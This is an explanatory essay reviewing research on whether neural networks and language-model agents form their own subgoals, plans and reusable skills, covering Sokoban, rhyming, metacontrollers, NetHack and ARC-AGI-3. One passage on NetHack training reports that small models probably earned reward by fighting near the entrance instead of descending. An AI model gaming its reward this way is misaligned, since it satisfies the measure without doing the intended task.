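| 1 | 95 | 34 | 56 | 32 |
| 2 | 90 | 30 | 73 | 31 |
| 3 | 99 | 28 | 81 | 4 |

The researchers kept the short route closed throughout but supplied only one arrow of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest. This is good evidence that the internal map guides many moves in a row.

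### A plan made of moves

A plan doesn't have to contain subgoals. A route of thirty arrows can specify thirty moves without marking a box's arrival at a target as a separate stage. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested two facts closer to a subgoal: which box the agent will deal with next and which target it will fill next. They edited the activations just enough to bring a probe's output to a chosen value, and counted how often the agent's behaviour changed to match. They used levels from the standard hard set, where greedy play fails.

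| Fact about the future | Probe's F1 score | Edits that worked (%) | Edits that worked, best case (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The F1 score penalizes both misses and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100. In the best case for box directions, an edit counts as successful if it works for at least one alternative direction that doesn't obviously get the box stuck.

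The next box is fairly easy to read from the activations, but editing them to change it rarely changes what the agent does. It may be readable only because it follows from the arrows, which do drive behaviour. The comparison isn't conclusive, because an edit at a single square leaves contradictory information elsewhere, and Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that this disrupts the network. Even so, the evidence for a plan in this agent is much stronger than the evidence for subgoals. The reward also favoured subgoals, because the designers had marked the natural intermediate stages by giving the agent a point each time a box reached a target.

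The two teams interpret the planning process differently. Bush and colleagues think it strongly resembles a search that works from both ends and evaluates its options. Taufeeque and colleagues saw the network revise its plan, but found no sign that it holds several plans at once and compares their values. They have low confidence in that negative result.

They also explain why waiting helps. Forcing the agent to wait six steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%. In the levels where it needed this help, the agent would otherwise push the first box onto a target about four steps too early. Without forced waiting, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of the 13,702 circles recorded on medium-difficulty levels began within the first five steps. On hard levels, the plan was worse than usual when a circle began, and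 it then improved 60% faster per step than at other times. Forcing the agent to wait six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. Ordinary reward training therefore produced a multi-step behaviour that mainly gives the network time to compute.

Part of what the network learned also transfers to larger boards. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its output stage, which accepts only one board size, with probes that read the next move. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than the training boards in both dimensions, so it had learned a way of extending routes that works on unfamiliar maps. This method differs from an option such as "take this box to that target", which an agent could start, finish and combine with others.

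### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Rhyming poems are a convenient test of whether they look further ahead, since the rhyme comes at the end of a line but the earlier words have to lead up to it. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

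Before the model had written any of its own line, its activations at the line break contained components for "rabbit" and "habit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the one for "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, which changed the middle of the line as well as its last word. They also inserted the components for "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. But they found components for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not always plan, or the method may miss some plans.

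Maar and colleagues used a simpler method that they could apply to 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. To change a rhyme from one family of sounds to another, they computed a steering vector

s = 1.5 × (average activation for the new family − average activation for the old family),

where each average covers 85 opening lines. They added s at a single position, either the line break or the last word before it. After an opening line that ended in "wing", for example, one model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the models normally rhymed correctly, except in some that rhymed poorly to begin with.

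In a second test, on the words leading up to the rhyme, the researchers removed the opening line and the final word, then asked the same model to complete what was left. In every model, the new ending belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance, so the earlier words already made that family more likely. The effect also appears outside poetry, where steering at the end of a question can change both the noun in the answer and the "a" or "an" before it.

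The planned rhyme works much like a subgoal, because it exists in advance and shapes a stretch of text. It is also reusable in a weak sense, since a vector computed from one set of lines works on others. But an option also needs a rule for stopping, which here comes from the verse form, since the line ends at the rhyme. The experiments also don't test whether a model can chain such targets to solve an unfamiliar problem, or learn a new task faster because it has them.

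### Imitating agents whose subgoals are hidden

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, most of them at Google, looked for multi-step actions that a model can recombine. They used two simulated environments in which an agent must visit coloured cells in a set order, and stepping on a wrong colour ends the attempt.

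The first environment is a seven-by-seven grid with four walls and eight colours. The colours form four fixed pairs, A, B, C and D, and each subgoal is to visit both colours of a pair in order. In the second environment, a four-legged robot called the ant must cross a smaller grid by controlling the forces on its eight joints. Each of the four colours in this grid is a subgoal.

The training data are recordings of expert agents. On the grid, a shortest-path calculation generated the experts' routes. For the ant, the researchers trained a separate agent that received the correct compass direction as an extra input. The recordings contain the experts' observations and actions, but no rewards or subgoal labels. On the grid, every training task consists of three pairs, such as A, C, A. The test task is twice as long (A, B, C, D, A, B), and none of its transitions from one pair to the next occurs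 in any of the 16 training tasks.

Kobayashi and colleagues then trained networks from scratch to predict the experts' next action a from the observations o so far. They used a transformer for the grid and a recurrent network for the ant. The networks also had to predict the next observation, so training minimized the sum over all steps of

−ln p(a_t | o₁ … o_t) − λ ln p(o_(t+1) | o₁ … o_t),

where λ sets the weight of the second task. Some of the grid models failed to develop usable subgoals when λ was very low, although the researchers suspect that this is peculiar to their environment.

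Inferring the subgoal helps a network predict single actions. An expert's first two steps may fit a walk to the red cell or the green one equally well. Once the steps favour red, a network that represents "going to red" can predict the rest much better than one that doesn't. Linear probes on the grid model recovered the current subgoal with about 30% accuracy in the early layers and about 50% from the middle onwards. Guessing among four equally common subgoals would give 25%. Perfect accuracy is impossible because the first steps are ambiguous, and the probes assigned a higher probability to the right subgoal as each walk continued.

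The next experiment intervened on the model. For each subgoal g, the researchers trained a matrix U that changes the activations e at one layer according to

e ← e + U e,

while the original model stayed frozen. This training did use subgoal labels. They then switched on the matrices in the order that the test task requires, and the models completed the longer, unfamiliar sequences with a high success rate. The matrices worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could read the subgoal all the way to the last layer. The later layers probably have to translate a subgoal into the next move, so a change near the end comes too late.

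Although the matrices were trained separately, the frozen network must do most of the work of finding a path around walls in a new layout, because a single fixed matrix can't do that. The matrices also generalized better to new sequences when the underlying model had trained for longer, which suggests that the model learned what the matrices control through ordinary prediction.

### A second network that finds the steps

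Those matrices needed labels. To find the multi-step actions without any, Kobayashi and colleagues attached a second network, the metacontroller, to the frozen model. It has four parts:

1. A summarizing network reads the model's activations over a whole recording, including the part that lies in the future.
2. At each step t, an encoder uses this summary and the past to propose a code z̃_t, a list of eight numbers. It draws the code from a normal distribution with mean μ_t and variance Σ_t.
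3. A switching unit sees only the past and outputs a gate β_t between 0 and 1. The code that takes effect is

   z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_(t−1).

4. A decoder turns z_t into a matrix U_t, which changes the model's activations as before.

The old code stays when β_t = 0, and the new one replaces it when β_t = 1. Values in between mix the two, so if a number is 1 in the old code and −1 in the new one, a gate of 0.25 gives 0.5. A code that stays for ten steps before another replaces it behaves like an option, with the gate as its stopping rule. The encoder needs the later steps as input during training because only they show where the expert was going, which is also why the probes do poorly early in a walk.

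The metacontroller learns by minimizing the sum over all steps of

−ln p(a_t | o₁ … o_t, z₁ … z_t) + α KL( N(μ_t, Σ_t) ‖ N(0, I) ).

The first term rewards codes that help the frozen model predict the expert's actions. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Penalizing it limits how much information about the future the codes can carry. For a code with a single number, the divergence is 0 when the encoder's distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and about 2.3 when it has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

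This penalty helps to explain why the codes last. When the gate is closed, the proposed code has no effect, so the encoder can output the standard normal distribution and incur no penalty. It incurs a penalty only when it passes on something new, and the penalty is smallest if it does that when the expert changes its subgoal. After training, the gate was nearly always close to 0 or 1, and it opened almost exactly when the expert moved on to the next subgoal. No term in the objective requires this, and the ant's observations and movements are continuous, with no visible breaks between stages.

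The codes are less precise than their timing. Kobayashi and colleagues collected codes that had led the ant to a certain colour and inserted them in new layouts at step 30, when the ant might already be heading elsewhere. The ant then reached the intended colour 36% of the time, compared with 23% without the intervention. For a transition missing from the training data, the rate rose from 10% to 24%. The effect may be weak partly because the codes came from random sampling, but a dependable "go to blue" action would succeed much more often.

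### Why the first model had to stay frozen

The researchers also trained the metacontroller and the underlying model together on the same objective, and the subgoals largely disappeared. To compare the two versions, they varied α and plotted rate-distortion curves. The rate is the KL term, which measures how much information the codes carry, and the distortion is the remaining error in predicting the expert's actions. Training is meant to reach the point on the curve where distortion + α × rate is lowest.

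With the frozen model, a small increase in rate produced a large drop in prediction error at the point where the switches began to match the subgoals. As an invented example, suppose that codes without the right switches have a rate of 2 and a distortion of 10, codes that match the subgoals have a rate of 3 and a distortion of 6, and more detailed codes have a rate of 6 and a distortion of 5.5. The codes that match the subgoals then have the lowest total of distortion plus α times rate for every α between about 0.17 and 4, so a designer would not have to choose α carefully to find them.

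When both networks trained together, this jump was missing. For most values of α, the gate opened only once, at the start, so a single code covered the entire task. The option-critic can collapse in the same way. A likely reason is that a trainable model can learn to produce a whole route from one code, while a frozen model responds only to changes that fit what it has already learned. Its responses are organized by subgoal, and the metacontroller has to adapt to them.

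This is the best evidence in the study that the subgoals came from next-action prediction. The metacontroller had the same gate and penalty in both cases, so its design alone doesn't explain the result. However, the curves for each environment come from one randomly chosen pretrained model, and the researchers judged by eye whether the switches matched the subgoals.

### Reinforcement learning inside the network

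Kobayashi and colleagues then used the codes to learn the test task from reward alone. The agent received a reward of 1 if it completed the whole sequence and 0 otherwise. Their method, internal reinforcement learning, treats the frozen model as part of the environment:

1. A new policy network reads the model's activations and chooses a code z. It replaces the encoder, which would need to see the future.
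2. The decoder turns z into a matrix, and the frozen model produces ordinary actions under its influence.
3. The same code stays in force until the gate passes a threshold.
4. The policy then chooses the next code. At the end of the episode, training makes its choices more likely if the episode went better than average.

The test task on the grid has six subgoals and allows up to 100 moves. If every code worked perfectly and the policy chose among the four pairs at random, it would succeed once in 4,096 (4⁶) episodes. When the pretrained model samples its own actions one at a time, it succeeds about once in a million episodes.

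That difference decides whether learning can start. The researchers compared internal reinforcement learning with a version of GRPO, a method now common for training language models. It gives each episode the score

A = (R − average R) / (standard deviation of R + a small constant),

where R is the episode's reward and the average and standard deviation cover one batch. If every episode in a batch fails, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing. At a success rate of one in a million, a million episodes would contain about one success. GRPO duly failed to learn either task within a million episodes, while internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate on both.

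Three other methods also failed. They included internal reinforcement learning with the jointly trained model, where the success rate stayed close to zero, and CompILE, which also learns to cut demonstrations into segments, but from the raw observations. The researchers had to adapt CompILE to their set-up, so its failure is weaker evidence against the original method.

The third is the most informative. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a metacontroller whose gate was always open, so the policy had to choose a new code at every step. This version succeeded fairly often at the start, which shows that varying the codes is a good way to explore, but it didn't improve with practice. When a long episode succeeds, it is hard to tell which choices deserve credit, and this is easier when the policy makes only a few. The researchers support this with a calculation for the simplest case, a single code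 per episode. They find that the noise in each update grows with the number of steps when learning works on raw actions, but not when it works on the code.

Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy in their tasks came from better exploration. In Kobayashi's tasks, exploration gave the agent its first successes, but the agent needed longer actions to learn from them. The results are compatible because Nachum's agents received much more frequent feedback, such as progress towards a goal, while Kobayashi's agent received a single reward at the end of a sequence.

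### What emerged and what people supplied

The subgoal representation in Kobayashi's models meets the definition of emergent abstraction, because the models are standard sequence models with no component for goals and are trained only to predict the next action and the next observation. The metacontroller does not meet it, since its designers gave it a gate, a small code, a penalty on information and access to future steps so that it would extract multi-step actions. It belongs with the agents built to discover options, although it searches a trained network's activations instead of the raw data.

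GRPO failed even though it started from a model that already represented the subgoals. The model kept reproducing sequences like those in its training data and didn't try the subgoals in new orders often enough to find a reward. Representing subgoals in its activations helped the model imitate, but it needed an added mechanism to explore one subgoal at a time.

The structure that the models discovered was also already present in their training data. Experts that pursued subgoals produced every recording, and the researchers built every task from the same few parts. The Sokoban agent had no expert to imitate, so it is better evidence that a network can form its own plan, but that plan consists of individual moves. Neither study shows a network inventing its own subgoals and then reusing them without help.

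Language models have a similar advantage to Kobayashi's models because the people who wrote their training text had goals, but human text is messier than the output of a shortest-path program. The underlying models tolerated random mistakes in the demonstrations, but the metacontroller found better multi-step actions when the demonstrations were cleaner, so the researchers trained it on cleaned-up data. They present language-model reasoning as a promising next application and warn that their results come from a controlled setting. ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists an independent implementation of the method from December 2025, but the entry reports no results.

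A convincing test at scale would start with a language model trained only on ordinary text. Researchers would freeze it, train a metacontroller on solutions to mathematical or programming problems, and compare the metacontroller's switches with step boundaries that people had marked independently. They would then insert the codes into unfamiliar problems to see whether each one reliably produces the same kind of step. Finally, internal reinforcement learning would have to solve problems that ordinary reinforcement learning can't solve with the same total computation, including the computation used to train the metacontroller. As a control, researchers would train an identical metacontroller on a barely trained model. If it did equally well, the steps would come from the extraction method and not from the language model.

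Even a success would leave open whether the model had formed the steps or copied them from human writers. The Sokoban agent could help answer this, because its network learned from reward alone. Researchers could first retrain the agent with a reward only for finishing the level, so that the reward doesn't hint at subgoals. They could then freeze the network, attach a metacontroller and check whether its codes correspond to jobs such as moving one box to one target. If they did, and could be recombined on new boards, the codes would be subgoals that neither a demonstrator nor the reward had supplied.

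## Do language models make and use their own higher-level steps?

Unlike the Sokoban agent, a language model can write down its higher-level steps. Its primitive action is a single token, but it may write "try small cases first" and then carry that out over two thousand tokens, or write a function and call it fifty times. Researchers can read these steps without a probe. It is harder to tell where the steps came from, because the models have learned from many plans, recipes and code libraries that people wrote.

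### Planning phrases in worked solutions

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, followed eight models while reinforcement learning taught them to solve mathematical problems. Some phrases in a solution steer it, such as "let's try a different approach", while others carry out the work, such as "so we add 5 to both sides". The researchers used a program to find the steering phrases:

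1. It collects every sequence of three to five words from a large set of successful solutions.
2. It groups sequences with similar meanings.
3. It counts how many solutions contain at least one phrase from each group, and keeps the 20% of groups that occur in the most solutions.

Tokens inside these phrases count as planning tokens, and all others count as execution tokens.

Early in training, the models quickly became more confident about execution tokens, which include calculations and formatting. After that, the main change was in the variety of planning phrases. Wang and colleagues measured it with the entropy

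H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of each phrase. A model that uses four phrases equally often has an entropy of about 1.39, and one that uses a single phrase 97% of the time and the other three 1% each has about 0.17. In most models this entropy rose steadily, along with accuracy and the length of the solutions. The two phases overlap, and the early one was short or absent in stronger models. The researchers also had GPT-4o sort the errors in failed solutions, and planning errors fell more than other errors did.

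They then changed the training to favour planning. GRPO gives every token in a solution the same score A, which here is the solution's reward minus the average for its group. Their variant, HICRA, changes the score of planning tokens to

A + 0.2 |A|.

If two of eight solutions are correct, A is 0.75 for those two and −0.25 for the rest. HICRA raises the scores of their planning tokens to 0.9 and −0.2, respectively. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 73.1% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition when trained with HICRA, compared with 68.5% with GRPO. On the 2025 problems, it scored 65.1% with HICRA and 60.0% with GRPO. The gains were less consistent with Llama-3.1-8B, where HICRA did slightly worse on two of six tests.

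The two levels come from the analysis, because Wang and colleagues chose to divide tokens into two kinds. Their filter measures how common a phrase is, not what it does, so a stock phrase that plans nothing could pass. The curves looked much the same after they removed a random 30% of the phrases, so the result doesn't depend on a few of them. But this doesn't show that the remaining phrases control the reasoning.

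HICRA comes closer to an intervention, but its bonus is always positive, so training can make planning phrases more common even if they are useless. If these phrases were equally common in the two correct and six incorrect solutions above, GRPO's scores would cancel out, while HICRA's would add up to 0.6. A bonus for random variety in all tokens didn't help, which suggests that planning phrases are a better place to encourage variety. Giving the same bonus to other common phrases would be a more convincing test, as would swapping one planning phrase for another mid-solution and checking whether the next hundred tokens follow the new plan.

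There is better evidence about where the phrases came from. Wang and colleagues argue that the models inherited these higher-level steps from human-written solutions in their training text, and that reinforcement learning rediscovered the steps and taught the models to use them more often and in more varied ways. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, instead cites their study as showing that hierarchy can "emerge naturally" in these models.

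### Training a model to write hints

*RLAD* (Qu, Singh et al., 2025) explicitly trains models to produce higher-level steps. These "reasoning abstractions" are short pieces of text that describe a useful technique, an intermediate result or a common mistake. In one problem, the task is to find the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. Since 2025 is 3⁴ × 5², the model's hint is to describe each divisor by its exponents and check that the largest exponent of each prime appears somewhere in the set. The hint reduces the problem to counting without giving the answer.

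RLAD uses two models. The abstraction generator reads a problem and writes a hint, and the solution generator tries to solve the problem using the hint. The solution generator's reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The abstraction generator's reward is the solution generator's average reward with that hint, so a hint that leads to six correct answers in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.75.

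This can go wrong in two ways. The generator could put the solution in the hint, so Qu and colleagues instruct it not to and use another model to check for leaks. The solver could ignore the hint, so they also give it problems without hints and don't reward it for solving them. A penalty keeps its behaviour on those problems close to the original model's, so the solver can increase its reward mainly by learning to use the hints.

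Before reinforcement learning began, the researchers trained the generator to imitate hints that OpenAI's o4-mini had written by summarizing solution attempts. They used only hints that raised another model's success rate. The table shows accuracy in percent for a solver with 1.7 billion parameters. When the solver received hints, its accuracy is averaged over four hints per problem.

| Solver's training | AIME 2025, no hint | AIME 2025, with hints | AMC 2023, no hint | AMC 2023, with hints |
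| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 33.8 | 36.3 | 86.4 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 37.9 | 34.9 | 86.4 | 82.0 |
| RLAD | 38.0 | 42.5 | 87.3 | 88.4 |

On AIME 2025, RLAD with hints did about 12% better than ordinary reinforcement learning without them. It reached 48.3% with the best of the four hints for each problem, but a user wouldn't know in advance which hint was best. The paper's headline 44% improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning is higher than any comparison in this table supports.

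Hints also lowered the accuracy of the ordinarily trained solver on both tests, so this model had to learn to follow them. A stronger model, o4-mini, could use them without such training, and hints from the small generator raised its accuracy from 80.4% to 85.8%. The hints also seem to add variety that repeated attempts alone don't. With 256 attempts per problem, 16 for each of 16 hints, RLAD solved 71% of the AIME problems at least once, compared with 65% for 256 attempts by the ordinarily trained model without hints.

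Qu and colleagues concluded from early tests with untrained generators and solvers that neither writing such hints nor using them "arises naturally". That was true of the small models they tested in 2025, but o4-mini could already do both. RLAD shows that an objective designed for the purpose can produce useful higher-level steps. However, its generator writes new hints for every problem and doesn't build up a stock of them.

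### Seventy-eight ready-made skills

In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) measured how much a language model gains when people give it a large set of ready-made multi-step actions. They used NetHack, a text-based game in which the player descends through more than 50 randomly generated dungeon levels to fetch an amulet and bring it back. Winning takes tens of thousands of turns or more, and a single mistake can end the game.

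Their library, CodeHack, contains 78 skills written in Python. *Explore* walks through unknown parts of the level, *fight_melee* attacks nearby monsters, and others open doors, put on armour or pray. Each works like an option that can start anywhere. It chooses key presses based on what happens and stops when it finishes or something unexpected occurs, such as a loss of health. The language model then picks the next skill.

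Cupiał and colleagues tested 14 models without further training. Each model played with primitive actions only, with skills only, and with both. Progression is the estimated chance that a human player who got equally far would win the game.

| Average over 14 models | Primitive actions | Both | Skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progression (%) | 0.69 | 1.88 | 1.98 |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
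| Cost per game (dollars) | 4.35 | 1.36 | 0.59 |
| Tokens per game (millions) | 6.72 | 3.54 | 1.74 |

With skills, the models achieved 2.9 times the progression at 86% lower cost, mainly because they had to make only about a fifth as many decisions. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, accounts for most of the average cost, at $50 per game with primitive actions and $6 with skills. Without GPT-5, the saving is still about 83%. GPT-5 reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games with skills and 3% without, but no model came close to winning.

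In MiniHack, a set of smaller tasks based on the same game, skills raised GPT-5's success rate by 55 percentage points on average. Its success rate rose from 28% to 97% on a task where it must find a wand and use it to kill a monster guarding the stairs, and from 0% to 25% on the hardest task.

Besides saving key presses, the skills store the map, calculate paths and contain expert knowledge of the game. One makes the sword Excalibur by dipping an ordinary sword into a fountain. The comparison therefore measures the combined value of longer actions and the human knowledge built into them.

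Models with access to both skills and primitive actions kept 95% of the progression that skills alone gave, at 2.3 times the cost. Primitive actions help when the library lacks a skill the model needs. In one game, a guard told GPT-5 to drop its gold, and no skill could do that. After several useless skill calls, including one to *explore*, GPT-5 dropped the gold with individual key presses, followed the exit corridor and went back to using skills. When the researchers removed whole groups of skills from the library, a Gemma model with both kinds of action generally lost less than one with skills alone.

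### Did training make up for the missing skills?

If general training readily produced higher-level steps, a model trained on primitive actions might catch up with one given skills by people. Cupiał and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B, with each set of actions, using the increase in the game's own score as the reward. The gains below are averages for the two models after 264 updates, calculated from the paper's results.

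| Gain from training | Primitive actions | Both | Skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deepest dungeon level | 0.38 | 3.24 | 2.72 |
| Progression (percentage points) | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Game score | 240 | 460 | 415 |

The skill-only models gained 7.2 times as much dungeon depth as the models with primitive actions. After training within that budget, the models with primitive actions still reached only level 1.5 on average, below the average of about 2.5 that the skill-only models had reached before any training.

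But the ratio depends heavily on the measure. It is 1.7 for game score, which the training rewarded, and 1.5 for progression. The score also counts kills and gold, so an agent can earn reward by fighting near the entrance. The models with primitive actions probably learned to do that, since they gained progression while hardly descending. Their final scores at least matched those of the untrained skill-only models.

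All the runs had the same number of updates, but the skill-only models saw far more of NetHack, because each update used stretches of 16 decisions and one decision to explore may cover dozens of key presses. Comparing the runs by training time gave the same ranking. Both budgets were small. Every run took less than a day on eight processors, and each processor that trained the model contributed at most about 135,000 decisions, while the Stratego program Ataraxos learned from 208 billion steps.

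The primitive-action models learned something general. When the trained Llama models moved to the MiniHack tasks, average success rose from 12% to 25% with primitive actions and from 57% to 62% with skills. Cupiał and colleagues didn't look inside the networks, so it's unclear whether the Llama model formed a routine for finding the stairs or just became better at choosing single moves.

The study shows that good skills help small models learn, but people wrote those skills, testing and repairing them over many games. It can't show whether a larger model would have needed them. In a different set-up with longer games, GPT-5.6 got much further without CodeHack than GPT-5 did with it. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6's best game in each run of five averaged 13.5% progression when it could write its own code and notes, and 24.5% when it could also search a complete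 record of its earlier games. GPT-5 with CodeHack averaged 4.6%. The comparison doesn't measure the value of the library, because GPT-5.6 is a newer model and its figures count only the best game in each run, while GPT-5's is an average over single games. But hand-written skills are clearly not the only way to get beyond the first few levels.

### Who designed the skill library?

Many agents now write their own skills. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) defines a skill as a reusable procedure that an agent can call later, whether a program, a set of instructions or a small addition to the model's weights. The best-known early example is Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023. *SoK* (2026) describes how Voyager wrote skills as code, tested them in the game, and stored the ones that worked under plain-language descriptions. For a new task, it could find a suitable skill and build on it.

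The language model wrote the skills in Voyager's library, but people decided to have a library, when the model should add to it, and what check a skill had to pass before being added. Newer systems divide the work the same way. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) has a fixed cycle in which an agent creates a skill, tests it, stores it and repairs it after failures. In *SkillFlow* (2026), human engineers wrote sensible rules for abstraction into the prompt: the agent should write something reusable and not "a task-specific note", update an existing skill before adding a similar one, and trust failed tests over its own account of what happened.

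The test for keeping a skill may matter most. *SoK* cites a benchmark, SkillsBench, in which skills that models wrote for themselves lowered success by an average of 1.3 percentage points, with only one of five configurations improving. A skill that describes the wrong lesson can mislead the agent every time the agent uses it, much as a poorly chosen option can slow learning. *The Regression Tax* (2026) compares three programs for writing skills. One keeps a skill only if the agent did better with it in a measured run, another checks only the skill's structure, and the third has the model criticize and rewrite its own draft.

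Skills that a model writes for itself can work well when similar problems recur. *SkillAxe* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on spreadsheet tasks. With a library of 69 skills it had written, the model solved 52.0% of the tasks, far more than with no skills. It solved the same share with a second library of only 22 skills, which a designed procedure had improved by identifying skills that caused failures. The model could evidently write useful skills without that procedure, but it also wrote many that it didn't need.

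These systems are in the same category as the agents built to discover options. They show that language models are good at filling a library that people have set up, but they don't show whether the models would have created one on their own.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a better place to look for skills that nobody asked for. It is a set of small puzzle games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by acting, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games and 110 that the organizers hold back. The score depends on efficiency as well as on finishing. Each level's score is the squared ratio of the actions a typical person needed to the actions the agent took, up to a limit of 1.15, so an agent that takes 40 actions where a person takes 20 gets a quarter of the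 credit.

When *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the benchmark, people could solve all the games and the best AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that gap closing, with scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026, 99.95% for GPT-6 in September and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. It also lists 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The early systems probably struggled partly because they had trouble reading the grid. When *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the games as short strings of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level.

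ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the most detailed account of a model making and using its own higher-level steps. In the standard test, the model can't run code but may keep notes from one turn to the next. Astra invented a shorthand for each game, although the instructions didn't ask for one. In a game where the player lengthens and shortens coloured bars, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to plan changes to two of them. Other notes recorded which point on the grid to click for each operation. An expression such as "extend8" works like a named action that the model made up.

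Astra scored 62.7% this way. In a second test, it kept its hidden reasoning between turns instead of relying on its notes, and scored 99.9%. At its highest reasoning effort, it used fewer actions in that test than the typical person on 96% of levels. On games it solved in both tests, it used about half as many tokens in the second, so carrying earlier work forward clearly helped. But outsiders can't read the hidden reasoning, and they can't tell from the scores whether it contains reusable steps or just a long list of observations.

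Agents that can run code leave more evidence. Fox and colleagues gave several models a code interpreter, a folder that persists through one game and, in the full version of their system, a complete record of that game so far. In a prompt of about 30 lines, they invited the agent to save "notes, state, or helper functions", but didn't ask it to write a simulator of the game. GPT-5.5 still wrote one for a maze where each move shifts two blocks, extended it when later levels added switches, and used it to search for routes of more than 50 moves. It got a perfect score in all five runs, compared with an average of 34% without the record.

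When ARC Prize tested Astra in the same system, the model built a small software library for a maze with guards. It began with a program for finding paths, then added programs for combat and for moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. Of these examples, this comes closest to a model making and reusing its own higher-level steps, because people didn't choose the skills or the order in which it built them. But people did invite it to save helper functions, and millions of programmers had already set the example by writing such functions.

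Fox and colleagues also tested how much the saved files matter by emptying the folder after every turn. When GPT-5.5 had no record of the game, this lowered its average score on the public games from 24.0% to 19.9%. When it had the record, the score hardly changed, from 41.2% to 40.7%. An agent with the full record can apparently rebuild what it needs or find it in its recent context. It also saves far less to begin with, using about 5% of its tool calls to save files, compared with 30% without the record. GPT-5.5 seems to have kept files mostly to make up for a short memory. But the test removed notes and programs together, so it doesn't isolate the value of saved skills.

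Other systems do tell the agent to model the game. *Schema*'s agents, for example, maintain a function that predicts the next grid, and test it against past moves. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games by itself and 85.1% inside NVIDIA's system, although the two tests allowed different amounts of computation. The system's agents saved working code in 22 of the 25 games. Much of a model's performance in mid-2026 therefore depended on structure that people had built around it. Since then, the newest models have done about as well using only their own reasoning.

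### Long tasks without long steps

Language-model agents can also finish much longer tasks than they could a year ago. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, most of which involve software. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour.

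A model's time horizon can grow without any change in the size of its steps, because the horizon measures only whether the work gets done. Completing a 27-hour task therefore doesn't show that a model broke it into larger steps, though many models do write plans and to-do lists. Suppose a task takes 1,000 small steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right with a probability of 99.93% finishes about half the time. If its error rate were cut in half, it could finish a 2,000-step task just as often. Getting better at noticing and fixing mistakes would also lengthen the horizon.

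Software also contains many abstractions that people made earlier. A single command can run thousands of tests, and one line of code can call a library that took years to write. In that sense, a software agent is more like GPT-5 using CodeHack than GPT-5 pressing keys. The 27 hours also refer to human working time, and a model that already knows a standard solution may skip most of that work.

Researchers would have to interfere with the model's work to learn how it does the task. They could change an item in its written plan halfway through and see whether the next hour of work changes to match, or remove the plan and see whether performance gets worse. Internal reinforcement learning, which chooses codes inside a frozen network, suggests a similar test for steps the model never writes down.

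### Separating invention from instruction

An agent may save a skill because it found that doing so helps, because the prompt suggested it, or because it learned the habit from human code. An experiment could distinguish these reasons by using games that repeatedly require a procedure absent from any model's training data. For instance, every game might contain a lock that opens with about a dozen key presses, in an order that depends on the colours around it. The agent would get the controls, a code interpreter whose files persist from one game to the next, and a reward for finishing.

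Researchers would vary the prompt. One version would describe only the controls and the interpreter, with no mention of notes, helpers or reuse. Another would invite the agent to save useful procedures, and a third would show a finished skill library for a different game. If agents saved a procedure for the lock only under the last two prompts, they would be doing it because of the prompt. If they also saved one under the first, it could still be a habit they picked up in training.

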